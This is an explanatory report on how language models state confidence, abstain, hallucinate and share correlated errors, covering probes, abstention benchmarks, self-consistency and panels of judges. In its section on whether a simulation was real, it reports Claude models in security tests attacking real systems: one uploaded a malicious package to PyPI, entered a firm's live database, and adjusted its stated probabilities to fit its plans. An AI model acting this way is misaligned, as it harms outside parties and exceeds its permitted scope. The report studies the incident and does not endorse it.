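
1. The probe estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly.
2. A table made from earlier tests shows how strongly to push the activations in the confidence direction to get a rating that matches the estimate.
3. The program adds that push while the model generates its rating.

This reduced the calibration error on a set of mathematics problems from 14.9 points to 3.7 for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The corrected rating is largely the probe's estimate put into words, so a developer who has a probe could display its estimate directly. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that the models contained the information but did not use it in their stated ratings.

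In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise its confidence ratings. They used two models with 3 billion parameters and checked the main result in one with 7 billion. When a model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, they replaced the wrong answer with the right one and asked for the rating again. They then used the cases in which the stated confidence fell sharply to trace the cause. About 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections accounted for most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. Much the same components mattered for different sets of questions, and they responded to whatever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right.

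Suppressing the ten most important components reduced Llama's calibration error on one set from 57 points to 1.8. But the Brier score was still 0.161, about the same as for a program that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence. The model may have started stating similarly low confidence for every answer without getting better at identifying its errors. A gentler adjustment left a larger calibration error, 6.3 points, but gave a better Brier score, 0.146.

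The rating also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented the same answers to six post-trained models either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message. Average stated confidence in answers presented as the model's own was 18 points higher when given as a percentage and 27 points higher when given on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. The models in Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 experiments could not distinguish their own text from other people's, but the chat format now marks who wrote what.

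### Training models to state low confidence

If activations contain information that the stated number leaves out, developers might train the model to express it. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers.

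The plan failed because this filter removed almost every example of low confidence, so the model learned to state 95% for every question. Discrimination fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, as an exploratory test outside the plan. Discrimination rose to 0.774, but accuracy was still only 49.7%, and the model almost always gave a rating of either 5% or 95%.

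Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a related problem in reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards well-graded responses. The reward can include a penalty for misstated confidence, such as the Brier score, but training can only act on confidence ratings that the model produces. Before this training, fewer than 5% of ratings from the three models they examined were below 50%. They proved that as a model produces a rating less often, the pressure to change that rating's probability weakens in proportion. After training with such a penalty, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

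Their remedy is to train the model first on examples whose confidence ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Each target rating is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the score for the particular response, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. Across many responses the targets average 0.4, matching the success rate, but the model still learns to rate right answers higher than wrong ones. This first stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement methods they tried, in tests mostly on Qwen3-8B.

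### How far the results apply to the largest models

Studying activations requires a copy of the model, so most of what researchers outside the leading companies know about the mechanism comes from models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar leave open whether the separation they found holds in larger models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but larger models did not always do better. When confidence was stated as a percentage, the extra confidence in a model's own answers was under 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen, which did worse than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen.

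Tests that use only stated confidence can include the largest commercial models, which generally do better than smaller ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model of a given generation had the better Brier score in every family. The almost uninformative ratings of Gemma 3 4B are therefore a poor guide to the best current systems. But good ratings from a large model don't show that it uses all the information in its activations, and only someone with access to the activations can test whether it does.

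### The comparison with certainty factors

Stated confidence resembles a certainty factor in that nobody has fixed what goes into it. MYCIN's experts sometimes raised a certainty factor because an organism was dangerous. A language model's stated confidence combines an assessment of the answer with a general tendency to give high ratings, a bias towards its own responses and people's habit of rounding to the nearest 5%.

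The main difference between a large model's stated confidence and MYCIN's certainty factors is that the model's confidence can be checked against outcomes. If a model states a 95% chance that its answer is right, testers can check the answer, and they can easily repeat this thousands of times. They can then correct the numbers without understanding how the model produced them. When Cacioli's retrained model stated 95%, it was right 77% of the time, and when it stated 5%, it was right 22% of the time, so a program could display 77% and 22% instead. Nobody could correct MYCIN's certainty factors this way, because they did not stand for any particular success rate.

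This makes the language model's stated confidence much easier to improve, as long as it varies with the quality of the answers. If a model states 95% for nearly everything, a correction can only replace that figure with the model's average accuracy. On LifeEval, a correction can fix the pattern by stretching the scale, so that 34% becomes 10% and 80% becomes 92%. But Qwen3-8B's confidence hardly changed between two mathematics tests of very different difficulty. A correction fitted to the easier test would leave it far too confident on the harder one, and users' questions aren't labelled by which test they resemble.

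## How large models come to answer when they do not know

People who ask a model for a fact seldom ask how confident it is, so a refusal to answer is often the only sign of ignorance they could get. They don't get that sign when the model guesses. Researchers have traced part of the internal mechanism that determines whether a few models guess or refuse.

### Recognizing a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of ignorance in the activations of Gemma 2, a family of small open models. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break activations down into thousands of "features". Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, as a probe is, but researchers don't choose in advance what it will detect and have to infer this from the texts that activate it.

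The model had to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names of all four types, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

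To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined to answer some of them. When they raised the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all, and when they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. Raising the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent an answer. Asked when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, the model first declined. With the feature raised, it wrote that he was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

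Ferrando and colleagues had found both features in the base model, before post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to use an existing signal to decline to answer.

Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, found that declining to answer can be the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks a question, and a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress this group. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan's sport, but declines with an apology when asked about the unfamiliar Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

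This arrangement goes wrong when the name is familiar but the fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The steps appear to be:

1. The question activates the "can't answer" features, as any question does.
2. The model recognizes Karpathy's name, which activates some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's name does.
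3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" group, even though the model has not retrieved a paper.
4. The model now has to name something, and it picks a well-known paper from Karpathy's field.

Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

Recognizing a name is probably a good guide, most of the time, to whether a model knows basic facts such as an athlete's sport, because names that appear often in the training text usually appear with those facts. It is a worse guide to details such as the title of a paper. The mechanism is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the activations by unusually large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Nobody has published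 a comparable account of the largest models of 2026.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. They cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The firm's "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, leaves out the questions that a model gets right:

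hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both with effort, the setting that controls how long a model reasons, at high. At maximum effort, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on the same questions.

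A model can have a low rate without knowing much, because the rate depends only on how it responds to the questions it cannot answer. A program that declines every question has a rate and an accuracy of zero. On an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that knows a great deal can also have a high rate.

The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with either the accuracy or the hallucination rate, this is enough to work out how each model's responses divide:

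| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 has the most right answers but the lowest net score of the three. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon is the best of the three if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers surely do that much harm when the question is about drug doses, but perhaps not when someone wants ideas for a crossword.

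Such figures depend heavily on the denominator. Opus 5.5 gives wrong answers to 17% of all questions, but to 50% of those it does not answer correctly. Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for results from their own tests. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a rate of 4.2% and later 2%, according to Fortune (2026). The same model had a rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience.

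That 51% was still a great improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 92% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also slightly less accurate. The hallucination rate fell further between Google's models. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the first AA-Omniscience ranking with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. That score and its hallucination rate of 88% together imply that it got about 54% of the questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 59% right, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Artificial Analysis dropped easy questions and added new ones in October 2026, but that can hardly account for a 77-point difference in hallucination rate.

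So models' tendency to guess can change greatly within a year while their knowledge changes little. The companies have not explained exactly what they did, but training is the most likely cause. Models that still guess on half of the questions they fail to answer correctly could probably guess much less. Whether a developer wants that depends partly on how it scores answers.

### Questions with no right answer

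The questions in AA-Omniscience are about facts that somebody knows. Other questions have no answer, or can't be answered from what the user has said. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

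Their benchmark combines 20 sets of questions and covers six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question contains a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background leaves out a necessary fact
- the user's intention is unclear

Some of the questions were ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final sentence deleted. A good response could say "I don't know", ask for the missing fact, or give a partial answer with a warning. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human judges 88% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

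The 20 models tested, mostly from 2024, were good at declining to answer questions that nobody can answer, but poor at declining in the other situations. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems but did not make it abstain more often on unanswerable ones, and sometimes made it abstain less. The models often made up the missing information. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats such failures as answers to a different question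 from the one the user asked. For example, a model that recommends a dose for a dog without being told its weight is answering for a weight it assumed.

The models had often detected the problem. Their written reasoning expressed doubt many times but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models also register internally whether a problem is solvable. According to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), these models tend to identify missing information early, yet write at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

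Developers therefore need to measure two abilities. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures how often a model's reasoning recognizes that information is missing, and how often the model then declines to answer. In a hypothetical case, a model notices the gap in 80% of unanswerable problems and declines to answer half of them. Teaching it to notice every gap would raise its abstention rate from 40% to 50%, while teaching it to decline whenever it notices a gap would raise the rate to 80%.

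Several remedies aim at that second step. One rewards short reasoning, which discourages a model from continuing after it finds that a premise is missing. Another trains the model to judge whether a problem is solvable before trying to solve it. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often just by adding instructions that described when not to answer, with little increase in needless refusals. They doubted that this repaired the models' reasoning about uncertainty, but the result suggests that some of the failure came from how the models interpreted their task.

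### Current models and a missing option

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, all at high reasoning effort, on 194 questions from Arctic research. Each question appeared in two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. The table shows four of the models, and its last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

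| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy when it chose an answer and the right one was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across the eight models. The increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

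The benchmark counts abstaining as an error when the right answer is present, which is harsh on a model that doesn't know the answer. Astra abstained on most questions but was right about 92% of the time when it chose an answer, so it was good at selecting questions it could answer correctly. It was much worse at detecting that the right answer was missing. It chose an answer to 37% of the questions when the right answer was present, and still chose one 26% of the time after the right answer was removed. Astra therefore seems to have picked the most plausible option on most of the questions it could get right, without checking whether any option was true.

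A user could infer little from Astra's abstention about whether the right answer is among the options. If half of the questions lack the right answer, the probability that a given question lacks it rises only from 50% to 54% when Astra abstains, because Astra abstains nearly as often when the right answer is there. Some of the options marked wrong may also be defensible, since the questions went through only automated checks and no Arctic specialist reviewed them.

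Astra's caution here is hard to reconcile with its record on AA-Omniscience. By that test's definition, its hallucination rate on the Arctic questions with a right answer would be about 5%, while Artificial Analysis measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, presumably the same model. The questions and effort settings differ, but a printed option to abstain may also make abstaining much more likely, so a low rate in one format doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

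The reasoning training of 2024 and 2025 made models worse at abstaining. Astra and the Gemini 4 models also reason before they answer, yet they decline far more readily than their predecessors, so the harm probably came from what developers rewarded. Wilcox and colleagues tested these newer models only with reasoning, so their results don't settle whether it still harms abstention.

### Evidence that the simulation was real

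A model can also be wrong about its situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it. They probably all belonged to security firms that scan new packages, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter that firm's live database.

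Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. When the scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It had explicitly described the evidence as simulated in 72% and hadn't addressed the question in the other 27%. Part of this gap arises because nobody had asked the model the question at the time.

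Bayes' theorem explains how a wrong premise can persist despite so much evidence. A sufficiently elaborate simulation would produce everything that the real internet produces. For anyone who considers such a simulation possible, each new observation has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the initial belief, which here came from the instructions. But the fresh copies could tell the difference, and even a small chance that the targets were real should have been reason enough not to attack them.

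Anthropic tested this by replaying the incident with edited evidence. When it strengthened the signs of the real internet just before the model committed to the upload, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45%, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of those replays.

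The model also changed its stated probabilities to fit its plans. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, with no new evidence.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now considers the models' own statements too weak a basis for that claim, and describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Ignorance is therefore at most part of the explanation. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

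### Doing without a list

A current language model can often catch the kind of trap that McCarthy set for MYCIN, such as a male patient with amniotic fluid. Its training text often links amniotic fluid with pregnancy, and cholera with an urgent need for fluids, so its developers don't have to foresee either case. Training on this text gives the model much of the general knowledge that Lenat wanted to enter by hand.

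MYCIN's check for names outside its vocabulary was narrower, but it worked every time. A language model has no such vocabulary of subjects, so developers and users have to infer where its knowledge ends from its behaviour, which changes with the wording of a question and the options offered. A model may also fail to apply relevant knowledge that it has, as the contrast between Mythos 5 and its fresh copies shows.

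The familiarity features serve roughly the same purpose as SCHOLAR's check on how much it had stored about Guyana, since both estimate how well the system covers a subject. But SCHOLAR's check was specific to agricultural products, and a person could inspect the list it used. A model can recognize Karpathy's name from its training text without having learned the title of anything he wrote.

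## When agreement among answers is not independent evidence

A model that invents the title of a paper may invent a different one the next time someone asks. Users can therefore ask the same question many times and distrust an answer that keeps changing. This check also works on commercial models, because it needs no access to activations or token probabilities. But all the answers come from one model, so they can all contain the same mistake.

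### Asking the same question many times

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models work through each problem 40 times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. They expected right answers to coincide more often than wrong ones. The method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. Answers that more samples agreed on were also more often right, so Wang and colleagues suggested using agreement to estimate a model's uncertainty.

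A program can easily count matching numbers, but matching sentences is harder. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning first. In the simplest version of their method:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten.
2. Another model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
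3. The program finds the share p of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy, which is the sum of −p ln p over all groups. It is zero if every answer means the same and rises as the answers spread out.

In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that 18 of 20 samples say G12C and the other two say G12D. The agreement is 90%, and the entropy is

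−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

An even split would give 0.69, and twenty different answers would give 3.0.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a discrimination of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. This suggests that many of the errors these models made were arbitrary guesses. But answers can also vary when a model isn't guessing, since Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models often write many different correct programs for the same task.

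### Errors that repeat

If 18 of the 20 samples had been G12D, the wrong answer, the entropy would still have been 0.33. The count shows only that the model would probably give the same answer about nine times in ten. More samples would make that estimate more precise, but would not test whether the answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuited to errors a model has learned from its training data.

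The method's value therefore depends on how often the model repeats the same error. When Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B was right every time on 48% of the questions and wrong every time on 36%. If it had given the same wrong answer all ten times on every question it always missed, its unanimous answers would have been right 57% of the time. If its wrong answers to each of those questions had varied, its unanimous answers would all have been right. Cacioli counted how many answers were right but not how many matched, so the data do not show where the model fell between these extremes.

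Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, did compare the wrong answers. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's first, wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at telling wrong answers from right ones when the errors varied, but 0.46 when they were self-consistent, slightly below the chance score of 0.5. It can do worse than chance because right answers sometimes vary a little, while self-consistent errors by definition don't. A probe of the model's activations scored 0.79 on the self-consistent errors.

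Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but their self-consistent errors remained about as common or became slightly more common. Checking for agreement therefore catches a smaller share of errors as models improve. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports an extreme case. On an official admission test for American law schools, leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on at least 92% of the questions, and they typically repeated their few errors all five times.

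On harder questions, an answer that most of a model's samples agree on can be wrong about half the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 samples from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions. Stopping once the samples agreed still saved computation, reducing the number of samples by 60% without making the majority answers less accurate.

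Reasoning before answering makes the remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the sampled answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so choosing the most common answer still achieved about the same share of the improvement that remained possible.

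### The effective number of answers

A formula from survey statistics gives the value of correlated evidence. If n answers have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as this number of independent answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation, r, is 0 if an error in one answer gives no information about errors in the others, and 1 if the answers always err together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of a single estimate by n. If the estimates are correlated, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r) times larger than if they were independent.

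Twenty samples with a correlation (r) of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent samples. A thousand would be equivalent to just under 2, because the equivalent number of independent samples can never exceed 1/r.

Samples from a single model can be even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough estimates of quantities. On the main sets of questions, the errors had a correlation of about 0.9 between two samples from the same model and 0.6 between samples from different models. With these correlations, twenty samples from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates, while one sample from each of two models is equivalent to 1.25. If the two models are equally accurate, one sample from each is therefore better than any number of samples from one.

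### Errors shared by different models

Different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models chose among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

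Having the same developer raised the rate by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. The most accurate models, which users would most naturally consult for a second opinion, are therefore especially likely to share errors.

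Random choice underestimates how often two models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that matching rates need to be compared with how tempting each option is. Ding partly corrected for this by allowing for how often each model chose each option letter when it was wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on only 14 questions, a very small sample, and matched on 10 of them (71%), compared with an expected 38%. For a user, the models' agreement is weak evidence whether it comes from a tempting option or from a falsehood both models learned.

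In a more encouraging result, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the smaller Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This does not contradict the leaderboard figures, which cover only questions that both models got wrong.

When nearly all models choose the same answer, their agreement can even expose mistakes in an answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

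### Panels of models and agents that consult one another

Developers often use a panel of models to grade other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes provided only as much evidence as 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, and its best member 84.2%.

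When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity still raised the odds that the panel was right about fourfold. People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be defensible. But the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

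Adding more judges hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on similar questions. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest members with weaker but less similar models raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, though the open-weight models were less accurate on that test.

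A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best member of the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But panels sometimes beat all their members. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges that did, although their votes were worth only 2.6 independent ones.

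Shared errors also distort the grades when one model judges another, because a judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. They also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked down correct answers they failed to recognize. A panel of such judges is therefore a poor check on questions that its members cannot answer.

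The same limits apply when one AI agent asks another for a second opinion. If the second agent sees the first one's answer before forming its own, it may adopt that answer, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence. Developers can avoid this by having both agents answer separately first. Consultation is most useful when the agents have different information. Anthropic's tests with fresh copies of Mythos 5 suggest that even a copy of the same model can help if the mistake came from the instructions or from earlier steps in the task.

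### Web pages that copy one source

A model that searches the web can find the same claim on several pages and treat it as confirmed. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most copies came through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection it came from.

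They then tested whether models give less weight to copied reports. Each model read reports of a false claim about an invented person and judged whether the claim was true. Because the person did not exist, the model had little evidence besides the reports. In one version, a note stated that all the reports were reprints of a single story. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim.

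| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with the note | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies of a report are no stronger evidence than one, but they persuaded the two small models far more, even with the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% with one copy to 76% with three, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the note it accepted nothing, not even true claims about invented people. A model that counted sources correctly would have returned to about 64% with the note, so Gemini seems to have treated it as a warning. It was also easily persuaded by rewording. Current models may do better than these older ones.

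Search systems can remove copies before the model reads them. In a simulated stream of news, showing a model only one report from each group of detected copies reduced the share of copied falsehoods it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but an attacker who publishes ten has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that at least one will pass as a new source. The detector also missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

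Metales and colleagues therefore built a second detector, which checks whether a later report adds new names, dates or figures. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

### Measuring overlap without knowing its cause

Counting each matching answer or web page as separate confirmation assumes independence, as MYCIN's formula did. MYCIN's builders had to guess how much the evidence overlapped, but testers of language models can measure this on thousands of questions with known answers. They can also record how often unanimous answers are right, without using a formula.

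Such a figure is an average over the questions in the test. If three news reports rest on a single interview, the builder of a Bayesian network can draw that interview as their common cause, and the network then discounts only those reports. Nobody can draw a comparable diagram for two language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes. It does not establish how much each contributes. Even ideal forecasters would have correlated errors, because an unpredictable event would surprise all of them.

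Without such a diagram, a user cannot tell whether two models worked out an answer separately or learned it from the same mistaken page. More complex voting methods do not solve this. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

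## How scoring and training reward guessing

Whether a program should give an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on how bad a wrong answer or a refusal would be. C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines for reading printed characters, gave the standard rule for this decision in 1957. Such a machine can name a character or reject it and leave it to a person.

Suppose that an error costs E, a rejection costs R and a right answer costs nothing. If the machine's best guess has a probability p of being right, naming it costs (1 − p) × E on average. The machine should therefore reject the character when

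p < 1 − R/E

If it costs 5 cents to have a clerk read a rejected character and a dollar to fix an error, the machine should reject a character whenever its best guess has less than a 95% chance of being right. If a rejection costs as much as an error, the machine should always guess.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be calculated from how many cases the machine rejects at each threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 80% to 82% makes it reject another 1,000 characters. About 19% of those guesses would have been wrong, so the change prevents 190 errors and loses 810 right answers. This works only if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes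 a separate threshold for each class. A machine that is overconfident about the letter O, for instance, could have a higher threshold for that letter.

### Watson's buzzer

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used a threshold of this kind. It scored each possible answer on many kinds of evidence, with weights learned from about 25,000 old clues, and converted the best score into a probability. It tried to buzz in only if that probability was above the threshold, normally 50%. A contestant wins the clue's value for a right answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one, so answering gains money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

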